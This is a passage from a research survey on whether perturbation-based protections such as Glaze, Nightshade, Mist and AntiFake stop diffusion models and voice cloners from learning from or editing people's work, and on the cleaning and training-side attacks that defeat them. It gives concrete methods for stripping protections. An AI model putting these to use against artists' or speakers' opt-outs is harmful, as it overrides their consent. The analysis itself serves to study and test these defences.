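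Detecting a poisoned picture doesn't keep it out of training if the trainer can clean it. If a detector only classified pictures as poisoned or clean, the trainer would need a separate way to clean them and might find it easier to discard them. LightShed detects the perturbation by estimating it, so the trainer can clean the picture by subtracting that estimate. The trainer then has little reason to discard the picture unless the remaining poison might do more harm than the picture is worth.

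A large company loses almost nothing by discarding one more photograph of a dog, but it may want to keep a good picture of a rare subject or the work of an artist whom users often name in prompts. A copyist who is fine-tuning on a single portfolio can't discard the protected pictures, because they may be the entire training set. The argument therefore doesn't apply when an artist uses Glaze against that kind of copyist.

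A trainer may not need to detect poisoned images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an encoder that is much less sensitive to faint perturbations. Its developers fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images, varying the share of Nightshade images and the strength of the poison, and report that the new encoder neutralised the attack. Unlike cleaning, it added no running time. A company with such an encoder could train on poisoned images without ever learning that their owners had objected.

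Even where companies discard the poisoned images they detect, owners get less than Nightshade was meant to provide. It was designed to make ignoring opt-outs risky in general, which would also have helped artists who had never heard of the tool. A company that can filter out the poisoned images avoids that risk and can still train on everyone else's, including those of people who opted out in some other way. Only the images of people who used Nightshade are kept out of the model, and the only remaining deterrent is the cost of running the filter.

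### What it costs to screen billions of pictures

Shan and colleagues expected this to take considerable computation, since any check has to run on billions of images. They were right about the cleaning methods of the time. Noisy Upscaling took up to four minutes per picture, and at that rate 5 billion pictures would take one graphics card about 38,000 years. BridgePure, at roughly two seconds for a larger photograph, would still need more than 300 years.

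An autoencoder takes much less computation because each picture goes through the network only once. Suppose a card can check 100 pictures a second, though this is not a measured speed for LightShed. A hundred cards would then check 5 billion pictures in just under six days, or in about two months at a tenth of that speed. Training a latent diffusion model already involves passing every picture through an encoder once, so screening adds a similar step to a much longer computation.

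A fast detector also makes the slow cleaning methods more practical, since the trainer has to clean only the pictures it flags. BridgePure could process a million flagged pictures in a little over three weeks on a single GPU. The published figures don't show how many pictures would be flagged. The University of Cambridge reports almost nine million combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade by June 2025, but one download may lead to many protected pictures or none.

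Each time a tool changes, the trainer may have to make new pairs, retrain the detector and check the collection again. A trainer that hasn't noticed the change will train on the new poison. A new version of Nightshade could therefore still do damage if enough people use it on the same concepts before trainers update their filters.

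## Have general-purpose image models made specialised attacks unnecessary?

BridgePure and LightShed both depend on matched pairs and a specially trained network. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Xavier Pleimling, Sifat Muhammad Abdullah and colleagues instead used ordinary image-to-image models, which alter a picture according to a written instruction. They gave the models protected pictures and a plain instruction to remove the noise. This attack is much easier because it needs no pairs or training, and the attacker doesn't have to know which protection the owner used. The team concludes that specialised attacks are no longer necessary.

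They tried four open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and one commercial model, the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why a request to remove noise works

The open models first use an encoder to compress the picture. Compression keeps what matters most to the picture's appearance and discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. This can happen even though protections have been found to exploit the encoder, because a protection computes its perturbation against one particular encoder, and another model's encoder may discard most of it.

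The model then adds some noise to the code and removes it, as in DiffPure. It was trained on an enormous collection of mostly clean pictures, so its output tends to look clean too. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-4o's generator works, so this explanation may not fully apply to it.

The written instruction is not always necessary. When Pleimling and colleagues ran the open models without one, SDXL still completely removed SIREN, a hidden mark that shows when somebody has fine-tuned a model on an owner's pictures. FLUX did need the instruction, since a detector found the mark in 47% of cases without it and 1.6% with it.

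Hönig and colleagues did almost the same thing with SDXL in 2024. Pleimling's team added the instruction, used larger models and ran a much wider range of tests.

### Six schemes, one of them against training

The team ran eight case studies on six schemes, and FLUX is the only model they tried on all six.

| Scheme | Purpose | Measure | No attack | After FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Prevent style mimicry | Right style among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
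| SIREN | Reveal unauthorised fine-tuning | Mark detected | 100% | 1.6% |
| UnGANable | Prevent face manipulation | Face reconstructed recognisably | 0% | 76.1% |
| PRC | Watermark generated pictures | Watermark detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| VINE | Watermark existing pictures | Watermark detected | 100% | 87.8% |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark generated pictures | Watermark detected | 100% | 79.1% |

Only Mist is meant to stop a model from learning. SIREN lets a model learn and makes the copying traceable. The team did not test Glaze or Nightshade.

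The watermark results also count against the claim that specialised attacks are unnecessary, because for two schemes, an attack that exploited a weakness of the particular scheme did better than a general model. FLUX left VINE's watermark detectable in most pictures. The researchers then noticed that the watermark was concentrated at the edges, and trimming less than 1% of the picture cut detection to 6.6%. UnMarker, a specialised attack, reduced detection of Tree-Ring to 18% when combined with cropping, while GPT-4o with the same cropping reduced it only to 56%.

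### Van Gogh and INSIGHT

For Mist, the team compared FLUX with INSIGHT, a specialised attack from 2024. INSIGHT starts with a photograph of the protected picture, which records roughly what a person sees and little of the faint perturbation. It then adjusts the protected picture until a model's internal response to that picture resembles its response to the photograph.

For the test, the researchers cleaned 19 pictures by Van Gogh, used them to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth, and generated 1,000 new pictures. CLIP then classified each new picture as one of 40 styles, with "post-impressionism" counted as correct.

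| Training pictures | Correct as first guess | Correct among first three |
|---|---|---|
| Mist, no attack | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Mist, cleaned with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Mist, cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

FLUX clearly did better than INSIGHT here. It is unclear how close it came to undoing Mist, because the team reports no score for a model trained on the unprotected paintings. The low first-guess scores may mean that the imitations were poor, or that CLIP had trouble telling post-impressionism from similar styles. Van Gogh is also an easy case for an attacker, since Stable Diffusion can imitate him without any fine-tuning.

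Both attacks left the paintings less like the originals, pixel by pixel, than Mist alone had. So FLUX produces a similar picture, whereas BridgePure largely recovered the original images on CIFAR-10. A similar picture may be good enough for a copyist, but it could lose some of the brushwork.

### The test on cats

The next comparison included LightShed and Noisy Upscaling, the strongest single attack in the study by Hönig and colleagues. The researchers protected 100 pictures of cats with Mist, cleaned them in different ways, and used textual inversion to teach a model a new word from each group of five pictures.

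Fifteen people compared the results with pictures from models trained on unprotected cat images. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each treatment had only about 20 pairs.

| Treatment of the Mist-protected pictures | Pairs in which the picture from unprotected training looked more realistic |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 18% |
| FLUX | 30% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 85% |
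| LightShed | 90% |

In a second study, six other people compared GPT-4o's pictures with those from the two specialised attacks and found GPT-4o's more realistic in about 95% of pairs.

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed "fails to effectively remove the Mist protection", but the first row of the table suggests that an attack had little to repair, because Mist had barely stopped the model from learning what a cat looks like. With no attack, the pictures looked about as realistic as those from unprotected training, though participants found them noisier. LightShed and Noisy Upscaling gave worse results than no attack, which suggests that they damaged the pictures.

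The set-up may have contributed to this. The researchers used the network that LightShed's makers had trained, but changed its output from 512 by 512 pixels to 256 by 256. LightShed subtracts its estimate of the perturbation, so a poor estimate adds a new pattern to the image. The researchers also adjusted FLUX's settings for this test but ran both specialised attacks with default settings. Comparisons can favour the attack developed by the researchers who run them, just as Mist's and Glaze's makers tested their protections under conditions that suited them. LightShed's near-perfect results also came from its own makers, so neither set of figures is enough to establish how well it removes Mist.

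A test on cats also can't show whether an attack preserves an artist's style. GPT-4o's pictures beat even those from unprotected training, probably because it had redrawn the cats more cleanly than they appeared in the original photographs. This helps produce a convincing cat, but an artist's style may consist of the very irregularities that such a model removes. The team did not try GPT-4o on the Van Gogh paintings.

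### A later comparison on art

A November 2026 test in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* gives a different ranking. The paper introduces a new protection and tests which attacks it survives. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on four works by each of ten artists, and the generated pictures were scored on how closely they matched the artist's style. A higher score is better for the copyist.

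| Treatment before training | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | New protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.252 | 0.341 | 0.145 |
| JPEG compression | 0.398 | 0.445 | 0.398 | 0.280 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.402 | 0.395 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| FLUX | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.377 | 0.368 |

Noisy Upscaling and FLUX each removed nearly all the protection, including the protection from the researchers' own method. This is stronger evidence than the cat study that a general-purpose model can defeat protections against training, because the protections had a clear effect before the attacks and the table includes unprotected art given the same treatment. The results for faces were similar.

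FLUX doesn't outperform Noisy Upscaling, though. On unprotected art, FLUX lowered the style score from 0.414 to 0.362, while Noisy Upscaling hardly changed it. FLUX may therefore lose a little more of the style, but resizing alone lowered the score for unprotected pictures to 0.375, so with ten artists the difference could be chance. Noisy Upscaling was also already available to attackers and nearly as easy to use.

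### When the attacker uses a different model

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied attackers whose model differs from the one the protection was computed against. They computed six protections, including Mist and PhotoGuard, against Stable Diffusion 1.5, then made 2,100 edits of portraits, animals and objects.

Switching to Stable Diffusion 2.0 hardly helped the attacker, and edits of protected pictures remained badly distorted. But five less closely related editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones, though the only evidence for this is a few example pictures without scores.

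Perturbations can still disrupt newer editors. The earlier protections had not disrupted Step1X-Edit, an open editor, but when the team recomputed three of them against it, its edits came out distorted.

The team's own cleaning tool, EditorClean, is FLUX with a little extra training on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added, none of them protected. It restored much of the editing quality for all six protections, and also for those recomputed against Step1X-Edit. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mismatch between models. FLUX's large size and skill at generating images could also explain it, and their tests don't fully separate the two explanations.

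They also tested training, with a budget of 8/255, about half of what Mist's makers used. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on various subjects with DreamBooth and measured how often a generated picture was recognisable as the right subject. In the other, they applied textual inversion to seven works by each of three artists and used CLIP to identify the style.

| Training pictures | Right subject (DreamBooth) | Right style (textual inversion) |
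|---|---|---|
| Mist, untreated | 34.7% | 0.7% |
| Mist, compressed as JPEG | 47.9% | 90.3% |
| Mist, cleaned with EditorClean | 61.3% | 99.3% |
| Unprotected | 59.2% | 99.7% |

EditorClean brought both measures back to about the unprotected level. For style, JPEG compression alone achieved most of that recovery, so an attacker barely needed a powerful model. As in earlier tests, the CLIP measure covered only the category of the imitations, not their quality. For DreamBooth, compression recovered about half of the loss, and the general-purpose model made a clearer difference.

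### Protected pictures that follow the prompt better

A perturbation can even help someone who wants to edit a picture. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and automatically scored how well each result matched the prompt. For photographs protected with PhotoGuard, the protected version matched at least as well in 54 to 68% of cases, depending on the prompt and the score. When the prompt asked for a new art style, the figure was 68 to 78%. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, it was 54 to 57%.

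Tang and colleagues attribute this to how diffusion models edit images. The model replaces what looks like noise with new content guided by the prompt, so a noisier code gives the prompt more influence. They found the same tendency when they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise, which supports this explanation.

However, the scores compare the result only with the prompt, so they can't distinguish a successful edit from a new picture unrelated to the original. For example, one prompt asked for two cats on a couch, starting from an unrelated photograph. A model that ignored the photograph could score very well, but the person in it would then be safe from manipulation.

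The finding also doesn't carry over to training, which Tang and colleagues deliberately left out. An editing prompt uses words the model already understands, whereas style mimicry relies on an artist's name or an invented label, whose meaning the model has to learn from the protected pictures. Giving that word more influence doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong meaning. Training also updates the model repeatedly on the perturbed pictures, while an editor processes each picture once with fixed weights. A perturbation that doesn't affect one editor could therefore still spoil fine-tuning, and a model in training might adapt to one that spoils an edit.

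### Do newer models weaken protections steadily?

On their project page, *Are Existing Image Protections Already Obsolete?*, Pleimling's team write that newer models remove protections far better than older ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they advise creators not to rely solely on perturbations. Their results show an improvement over Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not a steady one from one release to the next. The table lists the open models in order of release.

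| Model used for cleaning | UnGANable: faces recovered | PRC: still detected | VINE: still detected | SIREN: still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.3% | 87.8% | 98.6% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 63.7% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.8% | 26.2% | 81.7% | 0.1% |
| FLUX | 76.1% | 25.8% | 87.8% | 1.6% |

SDXL removed the three hidden marks more thoroughly than either of its successors, but it also changed the pictures more than FLUX did. An attacker can make any of these models redraw more of the picture, and FLUX removed PRC almost completely at a stronger setting. The newer models' main advantage may be that they damage the picture less when removing a perturbation. The comparison doesn't include Mist, so it gives no direct evidence about protections against training.

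Extra training on pairs of original and protected images can partly make up for an older model. The team trained a version of SDXL on 5,000 such pairs, using faces protected by UnGANable, which raised its recovery rate from 64% to 70%. Stable Diffusion 3 reached 78% without this training. None of these studies trained one of the newest models on pairs, and Pleimling's team didn't test BridgePure, so a specialised attack built on a newer model might do better than either approach alone.

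A copyist can also weaken a protection without cleaning the protected pictures, by fine-tuning a newer model on them. In the November 2026 tests, face protections computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked almost as well on version 2.1. All five older protections failed completely on SDXL, which has a different encoder and denoiser. The new protection kept part of its effect there, lowering the likeness score from 0.662 to 0.461.

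Other results suggest that some protection can survive even larger changes in design. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) reports that a face protection computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 disrupted fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, though less than it disrupted older models. The paper suggests that the drop comes from the newer models' transformer-based denoisers. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its protection transferred well among Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and had visible but inconclusive effects on Stable Diffusion 3.

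Protections therefore seem to weaken abruptly when a model's design changes, rather than gradually with each release. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, so a protection's success on either is little evidence of how it will do on a model with a new encoder. An artist who protected a portfolio against Stable Diffusion in 2023 could have kept most of that protection through one upgrade and lost it with the next.

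## Can a model learn from protected images without cleaning them first?

BridgePure, Noisy Upscaling and FLUX all change the protected pictures before training. An attacker can also leave the pictures unchanged and change the training method instead, and a test that covers only cleaning will miss this attack. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, for example, tests attackers who fine-tune with the ordinary loss, whether or not they clean the pictures first.

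### Linking the word to the wrong thing

Fine-tuning is supposed to link a special word to what the pictures show. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, argue that protections spoil this link. The caption describes a person, but the model no longer recognizes the perturbed picture as one. The model then ties the word to the perturbation, which is easier to learn than a face. This argument applies the shortcut explanation of unlearnable examples to image generators.

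They tested this with CLIP, which gives matching pictures and phrases codes that lie close together. Perturbing portraits moved their codes away from those of phrases describing a person's face, and a classifier based on CLIP was more likely to label the perturbed portraits "noise" than "person". This evidence is indirect, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP only to encode captions and has a separate encoder for pictures.

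Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined that separate encoder in *CAT*. They applied nine protections to four photographs, and every time the protection moved the photograph's code further than random noise of the same strength did. They also fine-tuned a model until it had memorised a single photograph, and it could learn the distorted codes about as well as clean ones. The denoiser apparently learns the codes it receives, but the encoder produces the wrong ones. This second test used only one photograph, though its result fits Xue's finding that the encoder is the weak component.

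Protection does affect the denoiser somewhat. In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured a denoiser training loss of 1.72 on unprotected photographs of faces and 2.15 on those protected with Anti-DreamBooth. Distorted codes are therefore harder to learn from, but not necessarily impossible.

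### Retraining the encoder

Designers of protections count on copyists leaving the encoder unchanged. CAT, short for contrastive adversarial training, changes it. The attacker adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ and keeps the original weights fixed. Training adjusts the adapters until a protected picture $x'$ comes back unchanged after encoding and decoding:

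$$\min_{\text{adapters}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x')) - x'\|^2$$

The attacker then fine-tunes the denoiser as usual, with the adapters in place. Despite the method's name, this loss doesn't contrast examples, and the attacker doesn't create new adversarial ones. The attacker also doesn't need unprotected originals.

Training an encoder to reproduce a picture that still contains the perturbation can work because the perturbation is faint in the picture and does its damage when the encoder exaggerates it. An encoder that represents the protected picture accurately will give it a code close to the original's. IMPRESS also encodes and decodes the picture, but it changes the picture until the output nearly matches the input, whereas CAT changes the encoder and decoder.

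Peng and colleagues tested CAT on photographs of five celebrities from each of two collections, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth and scored the generated pictures by multiplying the share with a detectable face by the likeness to the real person. The table shows four of the nine protections. MetaCloak is a later tool designed to survive ordinary image processing.

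| Protection | CelebA-HQ, no attack | CelebA-HQ, CAT | VGGFace2, no attack | CAT on VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.160 | 0.572 | 0.035 | 0.557 |
| Glaze | 0.363 | 0.610 | 0.387 | 0.607 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.471 | 0.662 | 0.456 | 0.584 |
| MetaCloak | 0.497 | 0.642 | 0.421 | 0.560 |

The score rose for all nine protections on both collections. Adding adapters to the decoder alone made little difference, which supports the view that protections do their damage in the encoder. The tables include no score for unprotected photographs, so it is unclear how much of the protection CAT left in place. They also don't compare CAT with cleaning.

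Glaze reports much less success with retraining an encoder, but it tested the attack on art and used human judges, so its results are hard to compare with CAT's. CAT's only test on art used paintings by Monet, whose style Stable Diffusion could very probably imitate already, and the paper shows example pictures but gives no scores.

Like IMPRESS++, CAT requires access to the model's internals. Its adapters take up about 100 megabytes, and larger ones generally work better.

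### Giving the noise its own word

Liu and colleagues change the captions rather than the encoder. The model may tie the perturbation to some word, so the attacker supplies one for that purpose. The attacker captions the protected photographs as showing the person "with" a certain noisy pattern, and ordinary photographs of other people as "without" it. The model can then associate the perturbation with the extra phrase and the face with the person's special word. When generating, the attacker asks for the person without the pattern. IMPRESS++ also used a word for the distorted look, but learned it only after fine-tuning.

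The complete attack also cleans the photographs first using a face-restoration model and an upscaler. Liu's team tested the parts separately, scoring likeness and picture quality on scales from −1 to 1.

| Treatment of the protected photographs | Likeness | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.271 | −0.425 | −0.348 |
| Cleaning only | −0.215 | 0.028 | −0.094 |
| Separate phrase only | 0.160 | 0.038 | 0.099 |
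| Both | 0.256 | 0.514 | 0.385 |

Changing the captions helped more than cleaning the images, and doing both worked best. Testing only cleaning would have made the protection look much stronger than it was. In a larger comparison of seven protections, including Glaze, PhotoGuard and versions of Anti-DreamBooth, the complete attack outscored nine cleaning methods every time.

However, these figures come from only four people, and the likeness score is questionable because a model trained on unprotected photographs scored −0.13, lower than models trained on protected photographs after the complete attack. The score may partly reflect how clear and sharp the faces are. The choice of phrase also mattered a lot. The best phrase averaged 0.344, while three others scored between −0.130 and −0.610, and the worst of these gave worse results than no attack.

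In another test, adding the separate phrase to the same cleaning step lowered the average from 0.29 to 0.10. But the phrase helped when the researchers computed a new perturbation to defeat the cleaning step. Cleaning alone then fell to −0.01, while cleaning with the phrase scored 0.08. So the method can work without cleaning, but an attacker may have to try several phrases. Liu's team evaluated it mainly on faces and left its use against protected art to future work.

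### Correcting each picture's code

The two-stage method from Xu and colleagues, called TS-LFO, lies between cleaning and changing the training. It keeps the encoder, the decoder and the pretrained denoiser fixed and searches for a better code $z$ for each protected picture:

$$\min_z \; \|\mathcal{D}(z) - x'\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|n_\theta(z_t, t) - n\|^2$$

The first term makes the code decode to the picture that people see. The second makes the code easy for the denoiser to process, as codes of ordinary pictures are. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the second stage, the attacker decodes the result, brings any pixel that differs too much from the protected picture back within a limit, and encodes the corrected picture again. Because this stage produces a corrected picture, TS-LFO could equally count as purification.

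Xu's team tested it on photographs of 50 people, 50 cats and 50 sheep, with protections at a budget of 16/255. The table shows results after DreamBooth fine-tuning on faces protected with Anti-DreamBooth. A lower FID means the generated pictures are more like the originals.

| Training pictures | FID | Likeness to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 172.4 | 0.465 |
| Protected, no attack | 364.3 | 0.256 |
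| Protected, IMPRESS | 312.9 | 0.360 |
| Protected, DiffPure | 202.8 | 0.428 |
| Protected, random noise | 186.6 | 0.436 |
| Protected, TS-LFO | 167.7 | 0.452 |

By these measures, TS-LFO undid nearly all of the protection, but adding random noise did almost as well. The difference was larger when the researchers asked 100 people to choose the two to four best and most faithful pictures from a set. They chose TS-LFO's picture 72% of the time and the random-noise one 49%. Noise also did much worse than TS-LFO on some other combinations, such as cats protected with AdvDM, where its FID was 334, compared with 250 for TS-LFO and 235 for unprotected pictures.

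The method recovered less with textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged. For faces protected with AdvDM, it reversed only about half of the increase in FID. It also takes six minutes per picture, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback but consider acceptable compared with 15 minutes of DreamBooth training. At six minutes each, 20 paintings would take two hours. They did not test the method on paintings or on Glaze or Mist, or compare it with Noisy Upscaling, so its value to somebody copying an artist is uncertain.

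### Adversarial training

For classifiers, changing the training is an older idea. In adversarial training, the trainer alters each picture during training in whatever way most increases the model's error, within a small limit $\rho$, and teaches the model to give the right label anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\; \max_{\|\eta\| \le \rho} L(\theta;\, x' + \eta,\, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the trainer's alteration and $y$ is the label. A model trained successfully this way can't rely on features that such a small change could erase. The shortcuts in unlearnable examples are features of this kind, so the model has to use the picture's actual content.

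*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports a 2021 finding that adversarial training easily breaks protections of this type, and introduced REM in response. Designers of later protections have continued to test against adversarial training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its protected data produced a model with 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the originals, and calls such a model "largely unusable in practice". It may be unusable as a commercial product, but a model that classifies three in four new pictures correctly has learned a good deal from the data. Some of the drop may also come from adversarial training itself, which can lower accuracy even on clean data. Adversarial training also requires much more computation than ordinary training.

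Much simpler changes to training can also help. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) found that using smaller learning rates, which make the model change more slowly, and stopping early gave much higher accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 pictures, over 60% for some protections. These were the highest scores at any point in training, and a real trainer would need some clean pictures to know when to stop.

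### Starting from a pretrained network

Designers of unlearnable examples have mostly tested them on networks that start with random weights. In practice, people often start from a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two starting points on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 for both. TUE and GUE are two later protections, and BAIT is the paper's own.

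| Protection | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| REM | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| LSP | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| GUE | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The pretrained network reached 84.1% on unprotected pictures, so TUE gave almost no protection. GUE seemed to work, but accuracy on its pictures rose to 71.4% with ResNet-50, a larger pretrained network. A protection's success against one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

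A pretrained network already has features for recognising a dog or a lorry, so it can lower its error by using the picture's content and rely less on the shortcut. Li and colleagues supported this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, one after another. Accuracy on protected pictures fell each time. The pretraining images also mattered. A network pretrained on photographs of house numbers reached only 28.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures protected with EM.

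Li's team tried the obvious response, computing the perturbation against a pretrained network, with three older protections. This lowered accuracy for REM from 74.5% to 56.1% but hardly changed the results for EM and TUE.

BAIT instead designs perturbations to override a picture's content. It gives each category its own perturbation and trains a pretrained network on the perturbed pictures with their true labels. It then adds the "cat" perturbation to a picture of a dog, for example, and adjusts the perturbation until the network classifies the picture as a cat. Such a perturbation should still be easier for a network to use than the picture's content, even when the network can already recognize dogs.

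BAIT worked well on CIFAR-10 but less completely on CIFAR-100, where networks reached 21% to 28% accuracy. Random guessing would score 1%, so they still learned something. BAIT withstood all but the strongest JPEG compression, which raised accuracy to 68.1%. Only its designers have tested it, and they did not try adversarial training or BridgePure. They say its use beyond classification is largely unexplored.

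Li's team also tested protecting only 90% of the pictures. With BAIT, the pretrained network reached 71.9% accuracy. Training on the unprotected 10% alone gave 67.6%, so most of what the network learned came from the clean pictures. With EM, accuracy was 77.3%, so the protected pictures added nearly ten points.

### Freezing the early layers

Li and colleagues mostly let every layer of the pretrained network change during training. People often freeze some layers (keep their weights fixed) to save computation. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested how freezing affects training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. Their ResNet-18 has four main blocks of layers. The early blocks detect simple features such as edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into objects. The AR protection generates its perturbations from a formula, without using any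 network.

| Protection | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | Pretrained, first two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 93.4% | 90.5% |
| EM | 18.5% | 43.2% | 64.9% |
| REM | 17.3% | 24.8% | 45.8% |
| AR | 13.9% | 12.4% | 79.3% |

Pretrained weights alone didn't defeat AR. Training on the same images from the same pretrained weights produced either a nearly useless classifier or a fairly good one, depending on which blocks the trainer froze.

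According to the paper, the frozen early layers filter out the perturbation because they respond mainly to the broad shapes and shading of natural pictures, whereas the perturbation consists largely of finer patterns. In the first two blocks, the network's responses to a protected picture and its original had a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. When a network trains from scratch, its early layers can adapt to the perturbation, and later layers then amplify it. Li's team also found that freezing early layers raised accuracy for several protections.

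Wang and Ni's group also computed perturbations against the pretrained weights. This held accuracy to about 28% when the trainer used those same weights, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer used other pretrained weights. An image owner can't predict which weights a trainer will use.

The group's own protection, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), is designed to get past the filter. It adds a penalty that keeps the early layers' response to a protected picture statistically similar to a reference network's response to the original. The perturbation should then pass through the early layers like ordinary image content and mislead the later ones. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, the classifier reached 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures protected with SSC, compared with 46.9% for the best older protection.

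That is a clear improvement, although 33% is still more than three times the accuracy of random guessing. Wang, Ni and colleagues built a harder test by pretraining a network so that its early layers focused more on image content. In the strongest version, accuracy on SSC's pictures rose to 55.3%. Nobody outside the group has tested SSC, and neither paper compares it with BAIT.

### Claims that a model cannot learn

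Whether a model can learn from protected images depends on how it is trained. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch learns almost nothing from images protected with AR, but a pretrained one with its first two blocks frozen can learn from them. A claim that a model cannot learn from the data must therefore specify the starting weights, the parts of the model that can change and the training loss. A trainer with a few clean pictures for testing can try several combinations of these and keep the best. BAIT and SSC extend protection to some pretrained networks, but neither has been shown to work against every choice a trainer could make.

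## Do protections for voices and music hold up any better?

Voice-cloning programs generate new speech in a particular person's voice. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) mentions a 2019 case in which fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone and stole $243,000. The paper's tool, also called AntiFake, adds a faint perturbation to a recording before its owner publishes it, so that a cloning program imitates the wrong voice.

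Voice-cloning programs usually have an encoder that turns a recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words. A second network generates speech from the embedding and a text. Recent systems can do this from a few seconds of audio without further training. Most voice protections therefore try to disrupt how an already trained model processes a recording, as PhotoGuard does for image editing. Other tools are meant to stop a model from learning from recordings during training.

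### How sound differs from pictures

Human hearing is much more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and a loud sound hides a quieter one. A voice protection can therefore put more of its perturbation where people are least likely to hear it, instead of applying the same cap everywhere. But it has fewer numbers to alter, since five seconds of speech at a common sampling rate contain 80,000, about a tenth as many as a 512 by 512 color picture.

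Voice-cloning programs also use encoders that differ in design and training data, so a protective perturbation has to work on several at once. Someone protecting art in 2023 could assume that the copyist would use Stable Diffusion's encoder.

Recordings often go through more processing than pictures do. A traditional phone line removes everything above roughly 3,400 hertz, including any part of the perturbation in that range. *SceneGuard* (2025) argues that MP3 and AAC compression can also weaken inaudible perturbations considerably, and proposes using audible background noise that suits the scene instead. Both formats save space partly by discarding sounds people can't hear, which can include these perturbations. An attacker could also play a protected recording through a loudspeaker and record it again, which would add echo and lose fine detail. *AntiFake* does not test this.

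### AntiFake and its four encoders

AntiFake looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that moves the embedding of a recording $x$ as far as possible without becoming audible:

$$\max_\delta \; D\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big) - \alpha\, M(\delta)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $D$ is the distance between two embeddings, $M$ measures how noticeable the perturbation is to a listener, and $\alpha$ balances the two aims. One version of the tool pushes the embedding past a set distance from the original. The other pulls it towards a different speaker. The user helps choose that speaker by rating how different five candidate voices sound from their own. Both versions compute the perturbation against four encoders together.

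Yu and colleagues tested AntiFake on four open cloning systems and one commercial service, ElevenLabs. They generated 60,000 clips imitating 100 speakers and selected 600 that sounded like the victim and fooled a speaker verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. This selection is good practice because it excludes clones that would have failed anyway. With AntiFake, at least 98.5% of the clones failed verification, and people rated them about 4.9 out of 5 for how unlike the victim they sounded.

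However, each of the four open systems used one of the four encoders that AntiFake had been computed against (AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP and ViT). A test by AntiFake's makers with fewer encoders shows how much this overlap matters.

| Encoders used to compute the perturbation | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6% | 20.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| AdaIN, GE2E | 100% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 36.8% | 88.6% |
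| AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 24.6% | 90.6% |
| All four | 99.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |

Speaker verification rejected 3.6% of YourTTS clones before AntiFake's makers added H/ASP, the encoder YourTTS uses, and 100% afterward. TorToiSe shows the same jump with ViT. The makers reply that AntiFake also worked on ElevenLabs, whose encoder they didn't know. This is evidence that the perturbation can carry over to an unknown encoder, but it comes from one service in 2023.

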